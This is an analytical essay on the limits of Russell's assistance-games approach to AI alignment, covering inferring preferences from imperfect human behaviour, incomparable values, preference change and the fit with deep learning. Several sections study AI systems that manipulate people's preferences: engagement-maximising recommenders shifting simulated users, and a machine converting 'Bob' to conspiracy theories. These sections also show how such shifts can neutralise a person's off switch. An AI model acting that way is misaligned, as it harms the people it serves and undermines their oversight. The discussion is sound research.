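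Armstrong and Mindermann used an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a machine does to help a person, some reward function consistent with the evidence makes its shortfall at least half the worst possible. Researchers already knew that two reward functions can lead to the same best behaviour in one setting. They can often tell those apart by watching the person in other settings, but that does not work here.

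When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the simplicity of each pair of planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both, and found that preferring simpler pairs leads to the wrong ones.

| How the person decides | What the person wants | How simple the pair is |
|---|---|---|
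| Fairly sensibly, with familiar human biases | Roughly what we would suppose | Probably complex |
| In exactly the reverse way | The opposite | About as simple as the pair above |
| By taking whatever is best at this moment | To do precisely what she does | Among the simplest |
| By taking whatever is worst at this moment | To avoid doing precisely what she does | Among the simplest |
| Without regard to what she wants | Nothing | Among the simplest |

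Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only two minus signs, so it adds almost nothing to the program. The last three pairs are simple because they contain little beyond the behaviour, which every pair has to reproduce. A realistic pair also has to specify how strong each bias is. In one experiment the paper cites, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human preferences would have to specify countless details like these.

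The results hold only for programming languages in which operations such as negation are short, which is a mild condition. The claim that the realistic pair is more complex than the degenerate ones is supported by argument but not proved. But the reversed pair is enough to make the point, because a machine that serves the opposite of what people want would be about the worst outcome possible.

People nonetheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not learn from observation, and suggest that a few simple ones might be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data.

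An assistance game already contains such an assumption in its human model, so the theorem doesn't refute the approach. For example, a machine that assumes Boltzmann rationality will never consider that Harriet might reliably act against her own preferences. The theorem does show that designers must supply this assumption themselves, because behaviour can't, and that they can't rely on behaviour to correct it if it is wrong.

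### How accurate does the model have to be?

Nobody expects a perfect model of human behaviour, so much depends on whether a slightly wrong model leads to slightly or wildly wrong inferences about preferences. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. Dragan helped invent assistance games, and she and her co-authors grant that if small errors could be catastrophic, the whole framework of learning rewards "seems ill-fated".

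They first proved that small errors in the assumed model of the human can be catastrophic. For any set of demonstrations in a task with continuous actions, they could construct a human who differs from the model by as little as they liked in every situation, and whose most likely actions are exactly those demonstrated. Yet the inferred reward has a squared error more than half the largest possible. The construction is contrived because it distorts the human's behaviour at exactly the points the observer happened to see.

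Their second, more encouraging theorem assumes that behaviour responds smoothly to preferences, in a sense called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. The expected squared error in the inferred reward is then at most a constant multiple of the average error in the human model, so a better model guarantees a tighter bound. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates the log-concavity assumption.

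They tested this in three small grid mazes and in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. They gave simulated players biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence in their control. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a program to imitate them. The people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred goal fell steadily as the assumed model moved from near-perfect play towards the way these people played. In each case the observer had to infer only one number, the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad, which is far easier than learning what someone wants from life.

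Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate at Oxford reached a more pessimistic conclusion, though they first identified one kind of modeling error that does little harm. Their 2022 paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed that an observer can be wrong about how noisily a Boltzmann-rational person chooses and still rank her preferences correctly. Suppose she picks tea over coffee 73 percent of the time. If β, which is higher when choices are less noisy, is 1, tea is worth 1 point more to her than coffee. If β is 2, it is worth half a point more. An observer who assumes the wrong β still learns that she prefers tea but misjudges how strongly, which matters if a machine has to weigh her wishes against someone else's.

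Other mistakes are much worse. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two reward functions rank all ways of behaving identically. If the observer is wrong by any amount about how much a person discounts future rewards, or about how the person's environment works, the standard models cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5, which is already very large. If the observed behaviour can differ even slightly from what the model predicts, no distance below the maximum of 1 can be guaranteed.

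A loan shows why the discount rate matters. Someone who values the next step's rewards at 90 percent of today's is indifferent to a loan that gives her 900 points now and takes away 1,000 at the next step. An observer could add any number of such loans to her reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts. But for someone who values the next step at 91 percent, each loan loses 10 points, and enough of them would outweigh everything else in the function. Two reward functions that predict the same behaviour at one discount rate can therefore predict very different behaviour at a slightly different rate.

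The two groups reached opposite conclusions because they allowed different sets of candidate preferences. Hong and colleagues assumed that the data single out one reward function, and in their experiments they searched a family too narrow to include anything like these loans. Skalse and Abate considered every possible reward function. They objected that real data seldom single out one candidate, that Hong and colleagues did not establish whether log-concavity usually holds, and that the error measure Hong and colleagues used can be tiny even when two reward functions rank everything in opposite order. But Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case and do not show how often a person's real preferences would produce it.

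Skalse and Abate acknowledge that narrowing the set of candidate reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided that the set still contains the true one. But Russell advises that the prior should never rule out a possible preference in advance. A designer of an assistance game who follows this advice gives up the best available guarantees about the human model, which come from ruling out a great many preferences.

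### When irrationality helps

Human error does not always make preferences harder to learn. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with many kinds of bias and measured how well an observer who knew the bias could infer what they wanted. In 20 small random environments with 64 possible sets of preferences, every bias except a distorted perception of gains and losses had some setting that made the person's preferences easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, given enough observations.

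Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a driving simulation in which the driver had one of four preferences about speed. They scored the observer by log loss, which is lower when the observer gives the driver's true preference a higher probability. An observer who knows nothing about the driver's preference would treat all four as equally likely and score about 1.386.

| How far ahead the driver plans | Observer's log loss |
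|---|---|
| 7 steps | 1.383 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 |
| 3 steps | 0.690 |

A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into the same gap whatever her preferences were, so the observer learned almost nothing. The most short-sighted driver swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed. The resulting score is about what the observer would get by narrowing four possibilities to two.

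The benefit depends on knowing the bias. When the observer treated biased people as Boltzmann-rational, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. For example, a short-sighted person who walks to a small nearby reward looks to this observer like someone who doesn't care much for the large one further away. In many cases, though, the observer did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong.

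That is the best evidence that the approach can work with an imperfect model, but it comes from simulations. As Chan and colleagues acknowledge, this is because experimenters can't check an inference about real people without knowing what those people want. They could find that out only by making assumptions about the same irrationality they were trying to study.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. Skalse and Abate extend their earlier papers in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They write that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and behavioural psychology, and they don't expect anyone ever to have an error-free model, except perhaps in very narrow domains. Researchers have tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, but a 2019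 attempt by Rohin Shah and colleagues, including Dragan and Abbeel, ran into significant practical problems.

### Russell's lost chess game

Russell's restatements accept much of this objection. In the longer of his 2022 essays, he gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move, which a machine might mistake for a wish to lose. He writes that to avoid such mistakes, the machine must take into account "the actual cognitive mechanisms of humans".

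Russell attributes the blunder to the limits of human computation, which also force people to act through the nested plans he described in 2019. His essay gives no method for inferring those plans from behaviour. In the 2024 talk, he still listed the "sub rationality" of real humans among the work to be done.

These statements concede that the approach needs a realistic human model and that nobody has one. They treat this as a scientific problem that more knowledge of the mind would solve. Armstrong and Mindermann object that part of the problem is not scientific, because no set of facts about a person's behaviour can settle which parts of that behaviour express what the person wants.

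Russell can reply, in part, that the theorem concerns behaviour and that cognitive mechanisms provide further evidence. If neuroscientists found how a chess player searches for moves, they could see that she looked three moves ahead and missed the fourth. They would find nothing resembling a process that works out the best move and then plays the worst. This would rule out the reversed pair and the other bizarre pairs.

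Even a complete description of a person's brain would not settle ordinary disagreements about what she prefers. The problem looks easy in chess because everyone already knows that players want to win. But if Harriet always books the cheapest room, sleeps badly and complains, a complete description of her brain might show that she chooses the room each time because of a dread of debt formed in childhood. Two people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether to describe that dread as one of her preferences or as a distortion of them, and a machine that serves her has to settle on some answer.

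### Can people simply tell the machine?

Russell's evidence about human preferences includes what people say they want. Harriet could tell the machine, for example, that she would like a quieter room. The 2022 essay counts commands, requests and permissions as human behaviour, along with choices and even artifacts and social structures.

Formally, this changes nothing, because speech is a kind of behavior and the reversed pair fits it too. A Harriet who reliably thwarts herself would also ask for the wrong room. In practice, speech helps a great deal, because people share the assumption that speakers mostly mean what they say. That is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for, and it is far weaker than a full theory of human bias.

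Relying on what Harriet says has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments in which people reported different values when the questions came in a different order, and others in which people changed their view of what was rational after hearing an argument. A machine that relies on Harriet's statements must decide which of them to believe, so it needs a model of how she talks about herself. People also tend to give instructions about things they notice. If Harriet has never connected her bad nights with cheap hotels, she won't ask for a quieter hotel.

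### When there is no single scale

All of this assumes that Harriet has definite preferences, however badly she expresses them. Some critics doubt that she always does. In standard decision theory, a person's preferences are complete, which means that for any two options, she prefers one or values them equally. A single utility function can represent her preferences only if they are complete.

Suppose the hotel trip would let Harriet see a dying friend but make her miss her daughter's wedding. She says yes one day and no the next. A small discount on the room would persuade her to go if she valued the two options exactly equally, but it would leave her just as torn if she couldn't compare them.

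Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, prove that a person forced to choose between incomparable options will look irrational to the machine, because she may choose at random and later reverse herself. They point out that developers usually train language models on such forced choices, where a rater must pick the better of two answers and can't say that neither is better.

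The mistake weakens deference as well as learning. A machine that assumes a single scale will take Harriet's wavering as a sign that the options are nearly equal or that she chooses carelessly. If it concludes that the options are nearly equal, it gains almost nothing by asking. If it concludes that she is careless and puts her error rate at one half, deferring in the original hotel example is worth 18 − 13 = 5, so it books without asking. She would probably most want to be consulted about decisions like this one.

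Benavoli and colleagues want to repair assistance games rather than replace them. Their earlier paper, *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), describes human models that allow for incomparability. In one, the person may return both options when she can't tell them apart. In another, she has several utility functions and rejects an option only if another is better according to all of them.

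This repair weakens the program's promise. With several utility functions, there is no single U to maximize in the off-switch theorem. If Harriet's "no" is better for her by one standard but worse by another, nobody can say that deferring gave her the larger of two values. At most, a machine that defers can ensure that she doesn't get an outcome worse than the alternative by all of her standards.

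Spizzirri (2026) takes the objection further in *The Specification Trap*, arguing that assuming a utility function is a normative commitment "disguised as a modeling choice". He draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. A machine can measure each value separately, but when it acts it must weight them, break the tie arbitrarily or ask a human. He thinks asking about every decision would not scale.

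Spizzirri overstates his case when he says that Berlin's view shows the assumption to be false, because that view, though influential, is disputed. A person who can't rank two options may just not have thought about them enough. Spizzirri's practical point is still sound. An assistance-game machine can hand the rare agonizing choice back to Harriet, but not every small decision that involves more than one of her values.

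Russell's published replies do not fully answer this objection. His reply to Noema's argument about plural values is about how to add up the preferences of different people, whereas the conflict here is within one person. The 2022 essay says that assistance games can accommodate humans who do not know their own preferences, but not knowing a preference is different from not having one. His thought experiment, in which someone watches a film of each of two future lives and then chooses between them, also assumes that the viewer would reach an answer.

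### How much has Russell conceded?

The approach does not need a model of human irrationality that is correct in every detail. Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that modeling the right kind of bias is often enough, and Hong and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the error in the inferred preferences is at most proportional to the error in the model. To that extent, the program's own researchers have answered the usual form of the objection.

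To get a guarantee from the bound that Hong and colleagues proved, designers would have to know how far their model of Harriet is from the truth, given her actual preferences. The researchers could measure this error in Lunar Lander because they had placed the landing pad themselves. To measure it for Harriet, designers would already have to know what she wants. Until someone finds a way around this, any proof that a machine benefits real people will rest on a human model that its designers can't fully check.

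Russell conceded in 2019 that a correct model of human irrationality was missing, and he has repeated this since without claiming to have found one. In the 2022 essay and the 2024 talk, he does not address the stronger claim that behaviour could not supply such a model even in principle. His third principle, that human behaviour is the ultimate evidence about preferences, needs an added assumption about how to interpret that behaviour. How to handle incomparable preferences is also unresolved, though others have begun to extend assistance games to cover them, with a weaker guarantee.

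## Whose preferences count when the machine can change them?

A machine that knew Harriet's preferences perfectly could still satisfy them by changing them to fit the world, which may be easier than changing the world.

Suppose she rates a month of evenings with a book at 10 and a month of evenings scrolling on her phone at 3. After one month of a feed tuned to hold her attention, she would rate reading at 4 and scrolling at 12. To keep the sums simple, assume her ratings change all at once when that month ends. Searching for better books takes work and might raise her rating of her evenings from 10 to 11, while tuning the feed would soon raise it to 12. The table compares a year of reading with a year of scrolling.

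| Who judges | A year of reading | A year of scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Harriet as she is now | 120 | 36 |
| Harriet as she would become | 48 | 144 |
| The average of the two | 84 | 90 |
| Harriet as she is in each month | 120 | 135 |

The machine should leave her alone if it goes by her present ratings and tune the feed if it goes by her later ones. Tuning scores slightly higher on the average of the two. It also scores higher if we add up her satisfaction as she feels it each month. She loses 7 points in the first month and gains 2 in each later month, so she is ahead from the fifth month. All this assumes that her later 12 is more than her present 10, but nobody has a common scale for comparing them.

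Russell's three principles do not settle which row to use. The first requires the machine to satisfy human preferences but does not specify from what time. The second is about uncertainty, and this machine has none. The third treats behaviour as the evidence of preferences, and after a month of the feed Harriet's behaviour will show that she likes to scroll.

Deference protects Harriet only at the beginning. She will refuse the whole plan if the machine announces it, but a feed works one post at a time. If her ratings drift evenly over thirty days, reading loses 0.2 points a day and scrolling gains 0.3, so she rates them equally on day 14. A machine that first asks on day 15 will get a sincere yes. From then on, she would use her off switch against a machine that tried to bring her back to books. In the 2016 games, what the human wants is fixed before play begins, so the off-switch theorem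 doesn't cover a machine that can change what the person holding the switch wants.

### Meta-preferences

Russell discussed the problem in some detail in *Human Compatible*. He distinguished preference change from preference update, in which someone learns more about what she already likes. The extreme cases of change are drugs and brain surgery. In less extreme cases, change can be hard to tell from update. Harriet's rating of scrolling rises from 3 to 12 whether she learned about her existing preferences from the feed or the feed changed them.

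He gives two reasons why preference change is a problem. First, it is unclear whose preferences should govern a decision. Doctors already face this, because people's views about end-of-life treatment often change dramatically once they are seriously ill. Second, there seems to be no rational basis for choosing to change. If Harriet prefers A to B, she has no obvious reason to undergo an experience that will make her choose B. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that they would follow the preferences he had before he heard the Sirens.

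A machine might deliberately change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy. Russell also rejects the obvious safeguard of forbidding machines to alter preferences at all, because every experience alters them a little, and so will any useful household robot.

He suggests, as "one possible solution", that machines learn people's meta-preferences, which are preferences about how their own preferences may change. Someone might believe that travel, a lively intellectual community or time alone to reflect tends to improve what people want, without expecting it to push her in any particular direction. He applies the idea to processes that change preferences, because wanting a particular change often means having the new preference already. A person who wishes she wanted less cake already prefers a future with less cake, and she needs help acting on that preference.

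This handles Harriet's case fairly well. She would probably object to a feed designed to capture her attention, whatever preferences it gave her, so the machine could reject it without choosing between her two sets of ratings. But the machine might change her meta-preferences too. Russell also concedes that people may strongly disagree about which processes are neutral.

In the longer of his 2022 essays, Russell leaves out meta-preferences and asks whether the machine should help the person of 2022, the person of 2035, or some average over time. He warns that a machine may gradually change people so that they are easier to satisfy, as culture and propaganda have long done for those in power. He also explains that researchers can't just assume that preferences are fixed, because newborn babies have nothing like the preferences of adults and must acquire them somehow. He thinks people do this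 partly by working out what would explain the behaviour of those around them, much as an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm does.

### Weighing one self against another

Russell's essay refers readers to *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2020), by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, for the question about 2022 and 2035. Derek Parfit had made the problem prominent in the 1980s by pointing out that people always evaluate their lives from some particular moment within them. Edna Ullmann-Margalit later argued that nobody can be rational about a decision that transforms the self, because the decision also changes the standards for judging it. L. A. Paul came to a similar conclusion.

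Pettigrew disagrees. He proposes that a person facing such a decision should take a weighted average of the utility functions of her different selves. For Harriet, let w be the weight on her present self and 1 − w the weight on her later self. A month of reading is then worth 10w + 4(1 − w), and a month of scrolling is worth 3w + 12(1 − w). Reading scores higher if w is above 8/15, or about 53 percent. The equal average in the table sets w at 50 percent, just below that threshold, so it narrowly favours the feed.

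The answer then depends on the weights. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues, including Russell and Dragan, call Pettigrew's proposal a significant step forward but see two difficulties. One is that a person who reconsiders the weights at every decision may make inconsistent plans. Suppose Harriet always gives 70 percent of the weight to her current self. Before her preferences change, reading scores 8.2 and scrolling 5.7, so she refuses the feed. Afterwards, reading scores 5.8 and scrolling 9.3, so she keeps it.

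The other difficulty is that Harriet's weights may not be separate from her preferences. When she says how bad it would be to become a contented scroller, she has presumably already considered how much that future contentment matters to her. Also, Pettigrew wrote about people choosing for themselves, whereas a machine choosing for Harriet could influence her weights as well as her ratings.

### Recommenders that shift their users

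Russell's favourite example of machines that change people is the algorithm that selects posts on social media. In 2019 he stated as fact that these algorithms maximize clicks by making users more predictable, often by making their politics more extreme, and he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), which he wrote with Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, is more cautious, stating that the extent of such manipulation in practice "has yet to be measured".

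They proposed that companies predict how a recommender would shift people's preferences before releasing it. They tested the idea on simulated users because they needed to see users' true preferences. Each simulated user's preferences are represented as a direction, and most start at about 130 degrees. At every step, the recommender shows a selection of items and the user picks one, usually one close to her preferences. Her preferences then move towards whatever will be convenient, given what she expects to see next. Users whose preferences are around 80 or 270 degrees choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

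Carroll and his co-authors generated 10,000 histories of ten steps each and used 7,500 of them to train a neural network to predict users' preferences from their past choices. They also trained some recommenders to maximize engagement at the next step only and others to maximize it over the long run.

For some of the recommenders they changed the goal. These had to offer items that were also good by two other standards: the preferences the user started with, and the preferences she would have developed if a recommender had shown her items at random. The random recommender stood in for having no recommender at all. The table gives the average value of the items that users chose, by each standard. (Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.)

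| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By starting preferences | By preferences after random items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, changed goal | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long run, changed goal | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-run recommender changed its users' preferences, as the tuned feed changes Harriet's. Users engaged with it more than with any other recommender, but what they chose had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The recommender that looked only one step ahead also shifted users' preferences, but less.

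With the changed goal, the long-run recommender stayed much closer to what its users had originally wanted. Carroll and colleagues describe its engagement as slightly lower, but the drop from 7.49 to 5.28 is about 30 percent, which a company that depends on engagement would notice. The high total is also unsurprising, since they had trained the recommender to maximize it and had deliberately chosen a setting that rewarded manipulation.

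A company would not know its users' true preferences, so the researchers repeated the test using the neural network's predictions instead. The network ranked the recommenders correctly, which is the more useful result, so a designer relying on it would have chosen the better one. But it scored the manipulative recommender at 7.17 in total, about twice the true figure of 3.36.

The experiment shows that a designer can measure and limit some shifts, at least in simulated users with simple preferences, but not which shifts to limit. Carroll and colleagues counted a shift as safe if it resembled what would have happened without the recommender. But people's natural development may also be bad for them, and a good teacher deliberately changes it.

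### Eight ways to choose the judge

In his July 2024 talk, Russell said there was some progress on the plasticity of preferences but did not say what it was. He probably had in mind the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues, presented at a machine learning conference in Vienna that year. Russell also joked that we don't need machines to satisfy people's preferences by manipulating them, because we already have politicians who do that.

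Its model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of a machine acting step by step in a changing world. In the usual version, an action *a* in state *s* leads to a new state *s′*, and a fixed reward function scores the move. Carroll and colleagues add a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action can now change both the world and the person, with probability

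T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

and each state of mind has its own reward function, R_θ(s, a, s′). The same event can therefore receive different scores from different versions of the person. A definition of alignment in this model is a rule for scoring a whole course of events. If θ₀ is the person's state of mind at the start and θₜ is her state of mind at step t, two of the simplest rules are

Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) and Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

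The first uses the person's original preferences to judge everything, while the second uses the preferences she has at each step to judge that step. They correspond to the first and last rows of Harriet's table.

Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" when no single plan is best under all the preferences the person has or could come to have. In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob now rates each round of being left alone at 10 and each round of conspiracy theories at −100. Once he has become a conspiracy theorist, he rates each round of conspiracy theories at 100. If each round is scored by the preferences Bob has at the time, converting him totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three rounds, and leaving him alone totals 30.

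They compare eight definitions and find a serious fault in each.

| Definition | Whose ratings count | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The machine converts Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Almost any influence pays if the person ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the machine keeps him one |
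| Natural shifts | Whoever the person would have become without the machine | The machine can't aim to improve on that development, and may still do harm |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the machine may not alter how preferences develop | Often the machine can only do nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | The machine serves clickbait and can't carry out long plans |
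| Privileged reward | One version that the designers treat as correct | The designers have to pick it |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Often the machine can only do nothing |

Carroll and colleagues show that a machine can have a reason to change a person's preferences even if it judges outcomes only by the person's initial ones, which seems the safest choice because it ignores future preferences. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he would hate it if he became one. A machine that serves the original Derek will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will then rate each round at −10 points. The machine does not aim to change his preferences, but he loses his ambition once he fulfills it.

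Judging outcomes by the person's preferences at each moment has a more general fault. Suppose a person can have one of two sets of preferences, and the machine can move her from the first to the second but not back. Carroll and colleagues prove that if her long-run average satisfaction would be higher after the change than it could ever be before, a machine that plans far enough ahead will make the change. The theorem applies to Harriet if the feed's effect is permanent, because 12 is more than 10.

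Shorter planning removes some of these incentives and creates others. A machine that planned only one month ahead would leave Harriet with her books, because the first month of scrolling scores only 3. But a recommender that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which people click on and later resent. YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid this.

### Letting every self have a veto

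Of the eight, ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The machine may follow a plan only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as having the machine do nothing. Among the plans that pass, it picks one that can't be improved for any version without making it worse for another.

Pettigrew had suggested a similar test for "nudges", which are attempts to steer people's choices without restricting them. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if people think afterwards that it left them better off. The feed passes that test, since the later Harriet is glad of it. Pettigrew would require people to agree both before and after. The feed fails his test, and it fails under ParetoUD too. The machine could still look for better books, provided the later Harriet would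 also rate them at least as highly as the old ones.

For Harriet, then, ParetoUD gives the answer most people would want, but it also forbids much else. In four of the five examples Carroll and colleagues work through, the ParetoUD machine takes only the default action. In the fifth, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than he aims for. The machine gets him to two by making him anxious enough about dehydration to aim for three. Carroll and colleagues mark this as hard to assess, which seems right, since the plan depends on frightening him.

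A tutor would also have difficulty passing the test, because at least one of the adults a child might become would probably wish the tutor had stayed away. A rule that forbids most upbringing can't be a general answer, since Russell's own example of why plasticity matters is that babies have to acquire their preferences from somewhere.

"Doing nothing" is also hard to define. Social media researchers have compared recommenders with chronological feeds, random posts and no platform at all, and each gives a different baseline. It would be even harder to compare a machine that people had relied on since childhood with its absence.

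### The same numbers with a different story

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that a ninth definition would do better. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and a machine can nudge her to exercise. While tired she rates the nudge at −100, but once energized she rates it at 100 and wants the machine to nudge her even when she is tired.

Diana's case has the same numbers and the same possible moves as Bob's. Yet many people would want the machine to leave Bob alone and get Diana off the couch. A rule based only on the ratings and how they change has to treat the two cases alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong by those people's standards.

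A defender of the preference approach can reply that the ratings are too crude. Perhaps Diana would endorse the nudge on reflection and Bob would not endorse his conversion. A better description of their preferences, one that included such meta-preferences, would then distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues agree that this information might help. Their model can represent meta-preferences only indirectly, and they suggest letting people rate changes in their own preferences explicitly. But they doubt that designers could ever collect everything relevant, and they expect that designers would still have to make contestable judgments about which versions of a person to trust.

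This matters more for Russell's program than for most others, because its main tool is the machine's uncertainty about preferences. Carroll and colleagues assume that the machine already knows every version of the person's preferences and how each action would change them. Even then they find no neat solution, and they conclude that the difficulty comes from preference change itself. More learning would not help in this setup, because the machine already knows what the present Harriet wants and what the later Harriet would want.

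The 2026 work on optimal learning algorithms lets preferences vary within the assistance game. This makes the game more realistic, but someone must still decide which preferences to judge the result by when the machine has influenced them.

### What is left of the first principle

In 2019 Russell conceded that plasticity was a serious challenge to his program, but he had a candidate solution. Five years later, he and four co-authors, led by Carroll, concluded that "a straightforward solution to the problems of changing preferences may not exist". They added that there may be no definitive notion of the best behaviour towards a person whose preferences change. This is a new concession, since it goes beyond Russell's 2019 book, but it is tentative. The co-authors remain cautiously optimistic because people manage to help their friends and children acceptably without a theory of changing selves,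 and perhaps machines can too.

That may be enough for a useful assistant, but it is a problem for a proof. The theorem Russell hoped for in 2019 would compare a machine's behaviour with the best behaviour possible. That comparison is not well defined if nobody can say what is best for someone who might become a reader or a scroller. His weaker claim of 2022, that the machine has nonnegative value to people, is less affected by this problem. ParetoUD amounts to making that claim separately for every version of a person. A designer could in principle prove it for a given model, but a machine that satisfies it will often do nothing.

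Carroll and colleagues prove that once designers have chosen a rule for scoring a person's whole history, they can turn the problem back into an ordinary one with a fixed objective. Designers can then keep the first principle's wording and call the machine's single goal the satisfaction of human preferences. But the principle no longer determines what the machine should do unless they also specify which of a person's preferences count and which ways of changing them are legitimate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) goes further and questions whether preferences are the right basis for alignment. It lists preference change among the problems that proponents of the preference approach, including Russell, have acknowledged.

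Russell wanted to avoid building a particular set of values into machines, but the extra clause is such a value. He could try leaving the machine uncertain about the clause and letting it ask Harriet, as he does with everything else. Harriet would now tell it to protect her from the feed, but after a month of using the feed she would tell it not to interfere. The machine would need the clause itself to determine which answer to follow.

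## Can assistance games be built with the learning methods now in use?

Every objection so far rests on the assumption that designers can give a machine a prior over human preferences and make it act on that prior. The companies behind today's leading systems do not build machines this way. They train a neural network by gradient descent, which adjusts its numerical settings little by little until its outputs score well. Nobody writes the reasoning that the finished network carries out. Critics therefore object that even a flawless assistance game would be of little use, because nobody knows how to build it into the machines people make now.

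### Where would the uncertainty go?

Rohin Shah makes the argument most clearly. Deep learning searches through possible programs for one that scores well in training. The intelligent part is the program the search finds, so that program would have to be uncertain about what people want and learn it by watching them. But training only constrains the program's behavior on the training inputs. Many programs behave identically on those inputs, and only some of them reason like the machine in an assistance game.

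Suppose a company trains a booking assistant on thousands of simulated customers, and it learns to ask before booking an expensive room. It might ask because it estimates what each customer wants and finds that the answer could change its choice, or it might have learned to ask whenever the price is above $200. Its training scores would be the same either way. But if a customer named Harriet later wants a cheap room, and the only one left is non-refundable and above a nightclub, an assistant that estimates what she wants will ask her first, while one that only checks the price will book it.

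Shah also had a practical worry. Assistance-game algorithms need explicit probabilities over a vast range of possible reward functions, and he expected human-level AI to arrive before good techniques for handling those probabilities. He would have been keen to work on assistance games if progress in AI had been coming from explicit planning or search.

*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* brought a similar objection to a wider audience in October 2022. Alexander granted that engineers had used inverse reinforcement learning successfully, for example to teach a program helicopter aerobatics from a skilled pilot's flying. But people had written the model of flight for that program, which had to learn only a few numbers. He saw no natural way to fit inverse reinforcement learning or uncertainty about values into gradient descent, because nobody knows how to translate any concept,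 even "paperclip", into a trained network's terms.

Russell replied that this is true only of AI based on deep learning. He said future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods, either because that works better or because people choose it for safety. His example was AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, which he described as an old-fashioned search-tree player. A neural network suggests its moves and evaluates positions, but people wrote the search that looks ahead and know what it is searching for.

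Yudkowsky accepted the example but thought it proved little about the real world. Programmers know everything about a Go board, including what counts as winning. They could train a similar system to make a webcam image look a certain way, but they don't know how to give it a goal about the actual paperclips in front of the camera. He added that nobody knows whether such a system would keep to its intended goal if the same training produced general intelligence.

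Russell's reply shows that the objection fails for AI in general, but how much that helps depends on which kind of AI leads the field.

### The 2022 forecast

In the longer of his 2022 essays, Russell had already predicted that the field would probably move away from end-to-end deep learning in the coming decade. Systems would again consist of modules with well-defined meanings, built on logic and probability theory, and deep learning would connect them to raw perception. He said that Waymo's self-driving cars already worked this way, but admitted that his view was far from universally shared.

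One reason was that trained networks often fail in unfamiliar conditions and need far more examples than people do. He thought these weaknesses might prevent flagship projects such as self-driving cars from succeeding. Another reason was that modular systems are easier to inspect, and designers can improve them by supplying knowledge instead of data. A modular system can still learn its representations, much as scientists have developed theirs, so he was not proposing a return to writing everything by hand.

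More than four years later, that shift has not happened. A survey, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), attributes AI's great successes in language, images, audio, video and control to scaling up computing power, data and model size. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes current assistants as language models that also plan, retrieve information and use tools.

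Russell expected logic and probability to do the reasoning while deep learning handled perception. In the assistants of 2026, the neural network does the reasoning and determines when to use a search engine or a calculator. A defender of the forecast could count the retrieval and the tools as a first step towards modularity, but the roles are reversed.

In the same essay, Russell called it "overly optimistic" to suggest that more data or computing power would be enough for general-purpose AI. In his July 2024 talk, he still thought that large language models might be a detour. The forecast has until 2032 to come true, but for now the most capable systems are the kind for which he accepted Alexander's objection.

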